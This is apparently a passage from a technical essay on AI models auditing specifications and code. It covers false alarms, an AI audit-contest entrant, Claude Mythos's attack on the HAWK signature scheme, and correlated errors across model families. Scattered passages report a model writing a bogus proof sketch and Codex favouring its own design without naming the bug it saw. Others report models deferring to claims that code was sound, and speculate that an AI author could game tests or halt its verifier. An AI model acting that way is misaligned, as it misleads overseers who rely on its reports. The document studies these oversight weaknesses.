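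The audits exposed mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For another seven papers, they showed that the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these papers has an inequality involving the logarithm of a number ℓ but omits the requirement that ℓ be at least 2. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the inequality fails.

AI audits can find errors that careful experts have missed. But the experts had already removed the errors they noticed, and they had no chance to look for errors the models missed. The paper also gives no count of the false alarms that the mathematicians had to dismiss.

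False alarms can make up a large share of an AI checker's errors. *Beyond Compilation*, by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), tested an automatic rule that accepts a Lean translation of a textbook statement only if it compiles and two AI judges both give it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations, the rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on only 76% to 91% of cases, so their majority verdict is an imperfect standard.

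False alarms become more of a problem as the translations improve. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a second review found real errors in only four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the models doing the second review and may have been lenient about its own work. Still, the pattern is expected. If a judge keeps wrongly rejecting the same number of translations while the translators make fewer errors, most of its rejections will eventually be wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also found that AI audits caught most faulty statements but flagged so many sound ones that people had to filter the results.

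### An AI entrant in an audit contest

Security contests come closer to equal conditions because everyone attacks the same target under the same rules. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool, built on a language model, that was entered in a contest to audit software for an upgrade of the Ethereum blockchain. The tool turns the protocol's written rules into a checklist and tests each program against it, so it looks for flaws in the code and assumes the specification is correct.

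The judges accepted 17 of the tool's 54 reports (31.5%), compared with 101 of 366 (27.6%) for the contest as a whole. Its reports were about as reliable as the average entrant's, but none of the 17 had high or medium severity. More than half of its false alarms depended on an attacker having powers that the contest rules excluded. People checked the tool's findings before submitting them, and a specialist took about 40 minutes to validate and write up each one. Other entrants may also have used AI, so the results don't cleanly compare AI with people.

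*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) reports the results of running an improved version on the same code after the contest. It found 8 of the 15 vulnerabilities that the judges had rated low severity or higher, and all 15 when experts helped. The cost was about $30 for each. The researchers already had the contest's answers, so 15 out of 15 isn't comparable with a contest score. The improved version also found four bugs that developers have since fixed, including one in a cryptographic library that none of the accepted contest reports had mentioned.

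### The attack on HAWK

The most striking AI success against a target that experts had already reviewed is the attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme lets someone sign a message with a secret key and lets anyone check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK is designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

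HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could exploit it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry and built an attack on it.

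For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its advantage over competitors. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

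The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model searched the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

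Mythos's attack on HAWK disproved the claim that recovering a key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which rested on an unproved assumption about how hard the lattice problem is. The attack did not exploit a loophole in HAWK's specification, which describes how to create keys, sign messages and check signatures. A proof that a program follows that specification exactly is still valid.

In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) found a flaw closer to a weak specification. HAWK's specification claims that the unmodified scheme has certain extra protections. Some of these must hold even if an attacker chooses the public key, but the reference program for checking signatures hardly tests whether a key is valid.

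The HAWK attack is also hard to compare with expert work. HAWK had survived two years of review, but the review was an open invitation and nobody recorded how many hours specialists spent on it. In December 2025, Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (2025) was still encouraging cryptographers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their specifications and proofs. A forum thread, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quotes NIST's view that HAWK's relatively new security assumptions needed to be better understood. So the reviewers knew where the design was least tested, but may not have had time to test it.

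A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack combined known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no new mathematics. This makes the attack less impressive as a discovery but more worrying for other designs, because a model can repeat a thorough search on each of them for the price of the computing time.

This result was easy to check because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers a key. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but that attack is far from practical. The model found it in about a week. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

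### Bugs that Claude missed at Category Labs

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reports several bugs that Claude missed in ordinary review. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they check whether a sender can afford the fee using a balance three blocks old. To make this safe, Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The engineers wanted to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay the fee when the transaction runs.

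The first design checked the reserve only in the sender's account. Suppose Bob sends a transaction that triggers code attached to Alice's account, and the code moves all her money elsewhere. Bob still has his reserve, so the check passes. But the network may already have accepted a transaction from Alice, who can no longer pay for it.

| Bug | How it came to light | Claude Opus 4.8, asked for an ordinary review |
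|---|---|---|
| reserve checked only for the sender | engineers were proving the design correct by hand | missed it |
| a raised reserve took effect at the wrong time | Codex, asked for a counterexample after a proof | found it |
| parallel C++ code relied on an outdated balance | a computer on the test network crashed | missed it |
| C++ code read past the end of an array | work on a proof about the code | missed it, despite a hint |

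People chose the properties, wrote the first formal model and wrote its Rocq proof, which took four person-weeks in July 2025. By January 2026, OpenAI's Codex could do much of this work. It adapted the model to a changed design, proposed a safe version of its own and proved it correct. When the engineers asked it to compare the two designs, it said its own was stricter but did not mention that theirs had a bug. When they asked for a counterexample, it found the bug on the first attempt.

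Asking for a counterexample also helped with the parallel C++ code. Claude repeatedly missed the bug when it had only the code and the design document. The engineers then gave it a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, and it produced a bogus one. When they told it to look for a counterexample to the specification, it found the bug. They now ask for counterexamples before proofs, because agents can spend days trying to prove something false.

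Kamba and colleagues got better results from the opposite instruction, which was to try to prove a particular property and report any gap. They adopted it after early experiments in which they simply asked their model to find bugs and 88% of its reports were false alarms. The two teams disagree about whether to ask for a proof or a counterexample, but both found that a model needs a precise statement to attack, so a formal specification is useful to these agents as an instruction as well as a target.

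Category Labs ran only a few trials, mostly on bugs its engineers already knew about. Such trials can show which known bugs Claude missed, but not how many bugs it would find that the engineers had missed. Claude did find a real bug in a C++ function that nobody had tried to verify, and in the sender-only design it found a subtler bug that a human reviewer had also caught. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

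### Valid reports and missed bugs

An older experiment shows why the share of valid reports is only part of a comparison. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that reads Python code and its documentation and infers properties the code should have. These properties are in effect a small specification, and the agent attacks the code by generating inputs that might violate them.

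The agent produced 984 reports on 100 popular packages, at a cost of about $5.56 per report. After dropping the lowest-scoring fifth, two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the remaining reports, chosen at random. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. These judgements were difficult, and before the two reviewers discussed their differences, their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

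Some false alarms came from the agent's wrong guesses about what the code was meant to do. The agent assumed that a function that calculates the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and reported that it didn't for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ. In a follow-up, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues sent the most serious reports to three paid experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. At that rate, human checking can easily cost more than running the agent, which cost about $10 per valid bug.

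The 56% figure doesn't measure how many bugs the agent missed. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ordinary code, using old versions of 20 software projects and a list of 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. On the Python projects, the property-testing agent found 0.9% of the listed bugs, even with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result across all 20 projects, finding 20.8% of the bugs with software that divided each project into small parts and ran a separate session on each.

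An AI panel, which usually agreed with a human grader, confirmed about 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs. Most of the findings were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. The maintainers' list is also incomplete because it records the bugs they happened to repair, not those they would have found in a deliberate search.

### Estimating what both sides missed

If two attackers search the same target separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither found. Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many frogs in the next catch have marks.

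Let N be the unknown number of flaws. Suppose humans find 20, AI finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Humans found 12 of the AI's 30 flaws, which is 40%. If the AI's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, humans should also have found about 40% of the total:

20 / N ≈ 12 / 30, so N ≈ 20 × 30 / 12 = 50.

Together the two sides found 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 different flaws, which leaves about 12 that neither found.

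False alarms have to be removed from the lists first. If ten of the AI's 30 findings were wrong, and none of those ten was among the 12 shared findings, the estimate would fall to 20 × 20 / 12, or about 33.

The calculation assumes that a flaw humans find is no more likely than any other to be on the AI's list. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a specification has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and that each side finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones:

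| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that exist | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by humans | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by AI | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65, or about 125 flaws. The two sides have found 115 different ones, so the estimate implies that about ten remain, when the actual number is 85, nearly all of them hard. In the extreme case, neither side can find a certain kind of flaw, for example because finding it depends on an unwritten convention that neither knows. Any number of such flaws could exist without changing the estimate.

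Two runs of the same model are an especially poor pair for estimating how many bugs remain. Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. An estimate from two such runs would suggest that few bugs were left.

The estimate can also be too high if the two sides look for different things. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the reviewer found 12 errors and the agents found five, with three in common. The formula therefore gives an estimated total of 20 errors (12 × 5 / 3), six of them still unfound. But the agents couldn't detect an error that appeared in both versions of a postcondition, and the reviewer found many of those, which reduced the overlap and raised the estimate. Chance also affects the estimate when so few errors are shared. With four shared errors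 instead of three, it would have been 15.

### Where each side leads

AI attackers do best when a target is precise and a machine can check the result. They can test every statement on awkward cases such as zero, notice how Lean groups a formula, and search at length through known techniques. They are also good at finding local mistakes. In Paina and colleagues' study, wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing support for a kind of input the program was supposed to handle made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

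That second kind of bug is harder to see because it requires knowing what the program is for. People are still better at this, and at deciding which properties matter or which attackers are realistic, but their advantage may not last. The audits of the *Annals* theorems found places where mathematicians had not written what they meant, and newer versions of Claude and Codex sometimes found bugs in ordinary review that earlier versions had found only with help from a proof.

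The main benefit of pairing an agent with a human expert is that each can correct what the other takes for granted. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent and a human expert each wrote up the same piece of theory for later formalization. The agent's version cost $70 and took two hours of computing and a day of human review, while the expert's took about five days. The human expert caught many flaws that the agent's simulated peer reviews had missed. But the agent's version stated a property that the expert had left out of their own version after wrongly assuming it was trivial.

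Human checking remains necessary when the AI repairs a specification as well as attacking it. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes a system that generates questions about a program and tests whether the program's specification gives the right answers. For one program, professional analysts independently reviewed the requirements, and those they flagged were more likely to be involved in failed questions. But for another, an expert checked 30 of the AI's corrections to the specification and found that five introduced false claims.

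A team that also wants to estimate what it has missed should have people and AI search separately and compare their lists only after both finish. The estimate depends on how many errors both found, which can't be counted if the AI sees only what the experts left behind, as in the *Annals* audits.

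## Independence from the author

An attacker needs to know what a specification is for. The agent that expected Easter always to fall on a Sunday reported correct code as faulty because it had guessed the intent wrongly. The author can explain the intent, but that explanation includes the author's own mistakes. An author who assumes senders are honest will describe a protocol in which nobody lies, and an attacker who accepts that description won't test what happens when a sender lies.

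An attacker's success therefore depends partly on what it reads, the order it reads it in, and who writes its instructions. Several experiments from late 2026 varied these conditions, mostly using ordinary programs and English design documents.

### Finding a bug with and without the rule

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how much knowing the intent helps an attacker. A logic bug is a conflict between what a program does and a rule it should follow. Such rules are often unwritten, and breaking one rarely crashes the program, so ordinary fuzzing tends to miss these bugs.

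The benchmark has 21 bugs in the database SQLite and three libraries for images or compression, all made public between 2016 and 2026. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* explains that the researchers counted a bug as found if one of those inputs produced different results in the old and repaired versions. In some trials the model had to work out the broken rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it.

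| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| an agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| the model attempts an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |
| symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of values | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

The model found almost everything when it was given the rule, so the hard part was working out what the code was supposed to do. But the researchers supplied only the rule that the code broke, which also told the model where to look. Someone attacking a real library with a list of 50 rules would have to check all of them. The scores of 20 and 21 are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a well-informed attacker would usually achieve.

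Newer models are better at working out the rule for themselves. Reviewing code without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of the improvement. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten that had become public by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model, and of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory can't explain why the rule helped so much, since it would also have raised the scores without the rule.

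These results apply only partly to specifications. The researchers could check each input against the repaired program, but nobody has a repaired version of the specification under attack, so someone has to judge each witness. Code also contains clues to its purpose, such as comments and how other code uses a function, but a specification may contain no trace of a condition that its author forgot.

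Supplying the attacker with the rule also has no exact counterpart when the target is a specification. An attacker on code can take the rule from the specification, but an attacker on the specification needs the rule that is missing from it, and anyone who could supply that rule would add it to the specification. The reviewers who approved Lahiri's specification for the elements common to two lists evidently didn't have its missing rule in mind.

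People can still supply evidence of intent from outside the specification, such as the original request or a published standard. O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* describes a tool that derived requirements from problems reported by users of Gson, a Google library for reading and writing data, and those requirements exposed a bug. User reports are valuable because they come from people who don't share the author's view of the code.

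A written requirement can also make a reviewer too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) showed that models judging code against its requirements sometimes reject correct programs.

### Specifications that copy a faulty program

Code is a convenient source of intent because it is precise and always available, but it can be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this case with 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received each program and the contest's task description, without being told that the program was faulty, and wrote a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. If the specification was faithful to the task, Frama-C should reject the program.

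For each model, only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. Many of the others contained syntax errors or misstated the task in some other way. The most dangerous ones let the faulty program pass:

| Model | Specifications that followed the faulty program | Specifications too weak to expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 | 35 |
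| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 36 | 33 |

Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last number instead. A weak specification might require only that the result be in the list, so both a correct program and the faulty one would satisfy it. A specification that repeats the program's fault would require the last number and therefore reject a correct program, as libcrux's specification rejected the correct rounding.

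The counts are rough because Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically, by running them on test cases. If a faulty program passed, they counted its specification as weak when the specification accepted at least 60% of the wrong answers and rejected at most 10% of the right ones. By this rule, a specification that copied the fault exactly would count as weak, since it would accept every answer the faulty program gives. People also classified a sample of 150 specifications by hand and judged that 48 followed the fault and 27 were too weak, so the main finding doesn't depend on the automatic rule. The models might do better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

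A postcondition copied from the code can be easier to prove, as one correct program in the study shows. The program counts the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows at each step by all the neighbouring cells. It returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 for step n. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When GPT-5.5 was also given the description, it defined the count step by step, with 4(n − 1) new cells at step n. The two definitions agree, but proving this takes an induction that Frama-C couldn't do automatically.

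The copied formula was right, but it would also have passed verification if the program and the formula had both been wrong. Developers who keep whichever specification passes will therefore tend to keep the copies.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having each model work out the expected conditions from the description before it received the code. Across the three models, this raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Adding several rounds of repair raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5's count fell from 256 to 251. The models' first reading didn't stay independent because they could revise it once they had the code.

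### Checks written before seeing the program

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) removed that freedom by freezing the first set of checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings and equipment loans, each with an English specification of ten requirements. It also wrote tests for its own programs. The same model then wrote more tests under different conditions, in a fresh session without the conversation in which it had built the services. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

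| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Tests that misread the specification |
|---|---|---|
| the builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| a fresh verifier with only the specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| a fresh verifier with the specification and the program | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| a fresh verifier with the specification first and the program later | 95.4% | 0.7% |

Sion and April preregistered one prediction, that the verifier in the last row would detect more faults than the builder's tests. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. The builder had often implemented a subtle rule correctly without testing it. For example, each payment carries a key that stops a retry from charging the customer twice, and the key must keep working if the customer logs out and back in. A fault that tied the key to a single login passed all the builder's tests.

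In the last condition, 27 detections came only from the tests written before the verifier saw the program, 7 came only from the later tests, and 186 came from both. This split favours the early tests, because the verifier already had them when it wrote the later ones. A verifier that saw the program from the start found slightly more faults than one that never saw it.

That result seems to conflict with the contest study, possibly because every program the builder wrote was correct. A correct program is a reliable guide to what the specification means, so reading it could only help the verifiers. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if the builder had misunderstood a requirement.

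The verifiers' questions are more relevant to attacks on specifications. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments. In four of five runs, the verifier with only the specification asked whether a rule about ignoring case also covered letters outside the basic English alphabet. In three runs it asked whether an empty payment key was valid. The verifier that saw the program from the start never raised either point, perhaps because the program's existing behavior made both questions look settled. But reading the specification first isn't always enough. A verifier from another developer did so and raised neither point.

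Each of these questions marks a place where the specification and the intent may differ. An attacker who reads the code first may assume that what the program does there is what was intended.

Independent checks also contain mistakes. Between 7% and 11% of the verifiers' tests failed on correct reference programs, but only 0.7% to 2.3% of the tests were wrong. Most of the failures occurred because the researchers' software ran some tests without the inputs they needed. The builder helped expose this defect by rejecting the resulting complaints and explaining why.

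Even a few wrong tests can do harm if a project automatically blocks any program that fails one. With the software defect corrected, the tests from the last condition would still have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Most of the wrong tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that can't be encoded. An author who can answer an attacker's complaints can catch such errors.

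### Reviewers who read the earlier discussion

Some of the intent behind a specification may exist only in the discussion that led to it. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested whether a reviewer should see that discussion. In this model, from Google, one AI session (the elephant) develops a design with a person over a long conversation, and a fresh session (the goldfish) reviews the document without having seen the conversation. This is a good test of whether a newcomer can understand the document, but a clear document can still depart from what people agreed.

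Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and had a model write a matching conversation for each. Fresh sessions of one Claude Opus model then reviewed the documents with or without the conversation.

| Planted defect | Example | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| the document omits an agreed decision | it requires event logging but not switching off disk writes during tests | 62.4% | 94.8% |
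| the document contradicts an agreement that only the conversation records | commands expire after five minutes, not 60 seconds | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| the defect is visible in the document | the text announces ten events and then lists twelve | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% follows from the experiment's design, since Farrag had discarded contradictions that reviewers could detect from the document alone. It still shows what an attacker misses without the discussion. If someone formalized the five-minute limit, a program could satisfy the contract, and an attacker who studied only the contract couldn't discover that people had agreed on 60 seconds.

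The omitted decisions are more informative because some of them leave clues. For example, a reader who sees that a design requires logging may ask what happens during tests. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the reviewer that had only the document found 79 in all three of its runs, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none.

Reading the conversation made almost no difference to how well the reviewer found defects that were visible in the document, so the extra text didn't distract the reviewer much. The conversations contained the correct agreements, each stated once in plain words. Real discussions include changes of mind and confident mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show whether those would mislead a reviewer.

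Planted defects were also easier to find than natural ones. Farrag added 11 documents with a real defect that someone had later corrected. The reviewer found three of the 11 defects with a conversation and four without one, though the conversations contained no information beyond the document.

### Who words the request

An author can pass on assumptions through the attacker's instructions as well as through documents. The blogger who attacked lean-zip removed every sign that the code was verified, fearing that the agent would give up early. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) supports that precaution. In the study, two models looked for signs of poor design in code, and changing only the wording of the prompt changed 40% to 72% of their decisions. When the prompt included a claim that the code had already passed an automatic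 analysis, the models usually went along with it.

The question a reviewer is asked affects what it finds, even when the prompt contains no false claim. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* reports an experiment in which five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it. The models caught serious production failures in 13 of 100 cases when asked for an ordinary review, but every time when asked what could break in production.

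In one task, a program had to retry failed requests to a server. The models wrote code that made every client wait the same amount of time before retrying, so after an outage the clients would all return at once and overload the server again. In review, the models called the logic sound. When the experimenter asked what would happen if 1,000 clients used the code simultaneously, the models explained the failure and the fix. That question nearly reveals the bug, so the perfect score partly reflects the experimenter's knowledge of it.

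Farrag's reviewers depended less on the wording. Their original instructions listed the kinds of defect to look for, and with these they found 62.4% of the omissions and 88.4% of the visible defects. With a later version that left out the list, they found 62.9% and 84.4%. A neutral request for a review may therefore be enough for some targets. The greater danger is that an author tells the attacker the work is sound, or restricts the search to the parts the author already worries about.

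Sion and April propose that the author's process should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. They also argue that the verifier shouldn't benefit when the author's work passes. An agent that chooses its own attacker's instructions could stop the search as soon as the attacker reports no problems, even if it doesn't intend to hide anything.

### What to share and what to withhold

The experiments suggest sharing what the users want at the start and holding back the author's solution until the attacker has recorded its own expectations. None of them tested the following order as a whole on formal specifications, but each step has some support:

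| Information | When the attacker should get it |
|---|---|
| the original request, relevant standards and users' complaints | at the start |
| decisions by the people who asked for the system, including which dangers they accept | at the start |
| the formal specification and its assumptions | after writing its own specification or examples |
| the program and its proof | after freezing a first set of checks |
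| the author's explanations and claims that the work is correct | after reporting its first findings |

The accepted dangers belong near the top because they prevent false alarms like the ones in the Ethereum contest that relied on powers the attacker was not allowed to have. But if the author alone chose those limits, the attacker should treat them as assumptions to challenge, like the assumption in a protocol model that the sender is honest.

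A user's decision can be hard to separate from an author's solution. In the Category Labs case, an attacker given the first design's reserve check as a settled decision might test only whether the sender kept enough money. An attacker given only the goal, that every sender can pay the fee, would have more reason to ask whose money a transaction can move, which is where that design failed. Someone should therefore mark which entries in a record of decisions are goals and which are ways of reaching them.

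The attacker eventually needs the withheld formal specification to show that a witness satisfies it, and the withheld code to find differences between the program and the model. Sosso and colleagues' agents followed part of this order by writing their own specifications before seeing the reference. Keeping the first version unchanged lets a person see whether the attacker later abandoned a good objection because the author's version looked convincing.

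Anthropic's Claude Code team has one agent review each change in a new context, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese news report. Other AI reviewers then compare the change with the rest of the code and with its author's written purpose. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to undo fell by over 40%. The team also relied on automated tests, security reviews and staged releases, so the improvement can't be credited to the new-context review alone.

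Some information should also stay hidden from the author. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder received the input that exposed a failure, the program's response and the requirement it broke, but not the test code. An AI author with access to all the tests could revise its work until they passed and leave flaws the tests miss. A single counterexample is enough for the author to reproduce the failure and object if the attacker has misunderstood the intent.

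## Shared training and model families

An attacker that never sees the author's explanations can still make the author's mistakes. If both run on the same AI model, they learned from the same data, so the attacker may also miss an assumption that the author made without noticing. Models from one developer or built on a common base form a model family and share much of their training. Using an attacker from another family is an obvious remedy, but only a partial one, because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

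### What a second attacker adds

Suppose that two attackers examine the same specification and that each misses a share m of its flaws. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one attacker's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is

m² + r m(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation r | Flaws that both attackers miss |
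|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 30% |

If the attackers miss different shares m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Running more copies of one model can soon stop helping. Each run is partly random, so a second copy finds some flaws the first missed, but no number of copies will find a flaw the model always overlooks. Suppose a model never notices about 18% of the flaws and misses each of the others 15% of the time. One copy then misses 30% and two copies miss 19.5%, as in the third row of the table. Ten copies still miss about 18%, whereas ten attackers that each missed 30% independently would together miss about six flaws in a million.

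Other patterns fit the same 30% and 19.5%. If the model could find every flaw, but some only rarely, ten copies together could miss about 7%. A trial with two copies therefore can't predict how well ten would do.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before AI models could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a system runs all of them and uses the majority output. Lean users who run two independent kernels rely on a similar idea. N-version programming works best if the programs fail on different inputs, and in 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

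*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts the experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the experimenters then ran all of them on a million more. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

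Eckhardt and Lee explained how programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that one input in ten is hard, and that a typical program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 2.5% of all inputs.

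Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, θ² averages to the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. The same reasoning applies to attackers, with flaws in place of inputs. For attackers drawn from the same pool, r is the variance in how hard the flaws are to find, divided by m(1 − m).

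Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million further inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

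The most common mistake was in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

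Changing the agent system did little to prevent shared mistakes. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It limited the effect of isolated bad programs, including one that failed on 10,469 inputs, but some groups still failed on 419.

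A few failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows two ways to measure an angle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers near a threshold, because the specification compares numbers with a tolerance. So comparing separately written programs can expose an ambiguous passage, unless their authors all read it the same way.

The experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 contest problems, with programs by twelve models in five languages. It compared the reliability that voting added with the reliability it would have added if failures were independent. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected under independence, and groups of five achieved 44%. For groups from a single model,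 the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt, for example by asking for an unconventional solution, barely helped.

The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is discouraging for attackers because many loopholes involve edge cases such as zero or an empty list. Failures that looked different also often had the same cause. For a problem about values on a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs made the same mistake: they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored where the values were.

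No group of programs was more reliable than the best model alone. This result doesn't apply to attackers, because a vote needs a majority to be right, while a team of attackers needs only one member to find a flaw and produce a witness. Adding a weak attacker may add false alarms, but the team still has every flaw the others found.

### How alike models err

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, the models matched 60% of the time. Random choices would match 33% of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

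With accuracy and other characteristics held constant, sharing a developer increased agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the larger leaderboard. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer. The regression predicts about 13 points more agreement there for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points.

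Models from different developers may also be related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than random choice, because even unrelated models tend to favor some of the same wrong answers. For each question, it uses the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers would match anyway.

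Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

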